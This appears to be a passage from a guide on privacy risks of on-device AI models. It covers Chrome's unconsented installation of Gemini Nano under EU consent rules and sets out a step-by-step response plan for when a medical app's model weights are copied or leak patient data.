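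Automatic installation helps a company replace a leaky model quickly, but it can override the user's wishes. PPC Land's *Chrome silently installs 4 GB Gemini Nano on your device, researcher warns* (2026) reports privacy researcher Alexander Hanff's findings that Chrome installed its model without asking and reinstalled it after users deleted it. Hanff argues that this breaks European privacy law. The EU's ePrivacy Directive generally requires consent before a company stores information on someone's device, unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the person requested. Kerns notes that users can turn off Chrome's on-device AI in the settings, but offering that setting is not the same as asking for consent before installation.

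In May 2026, ConductAtlas, a website that assesses companies' conduct, reported that no regulator had taken enforcement action over the installation. Jurisdiction may be one obstacle. Hanff says in That Privacy Guy's *GTA 6, player profiling and the law* that Malta's regulator, replying to his separate complaint against Anthropic, said it could not protect Maltese citizens under the directive against technology companies established elsewhere. A cautious company would ask before the first installation, explain that security updates will follow, and treat deletion by the user as final.

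### The day a model turns up copied or leaking

The company should prepare before release by recording the hash of every file, testing the off switch and giving outsiders a way to report problems. It can then follow this plan:

1. In the first hours, identify the file. Compare its hash with the records, or look for a watermark if someone has altered it. Save the evidence without spreading any patient's data.
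2. Stop distributing that version. Withdraw the download, stop issuing its keys and ask any website hosting the copy to remove it.
3. Decide whether to switch the feature off. A stolen copy doesn't make the app less accurate, so users may be better off if it keeps running. If the app itself displays patients' data or someone has tampered with the model it ships, switch it off and tell users where they can have a mole checked.
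4. On the first day, find out what the file reveals. Look up its privacy tests, then repeat the reported attack on it alone and together with every other released version. Try to establish whether anyone has already used the weakness, and who.
5. Within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, notify the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the weights are not anonymous, assume that a public copy is a breach. Check the 24-hour deadline under the Cyber Resilience Act too. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the proposed GDPR changes include a new approach to incident reporting, so these deadlines may change.
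6. Tell the hospitals promptly, and tell the patients if the risk to them is high. Explain what an attacker could learn and what they would need to know already. Patients can't change a diagnosis as they would a stolen password.
7. Record every decision and the reasons for it. According to CNIL, a company may escape liability if it tested properly, an unforeseeable advance then made extraction possible, and it responded well. In serious cases, CNIL can order a company to retrain or remove the model.
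8. Don't rush out a version that merely omits the exposed patients. Test it against the leaked file first, and if the comparison reveals too much, move the feature to a server.
9. Count how many phones have deleted the leaked version, and include that version in every future privacy test.
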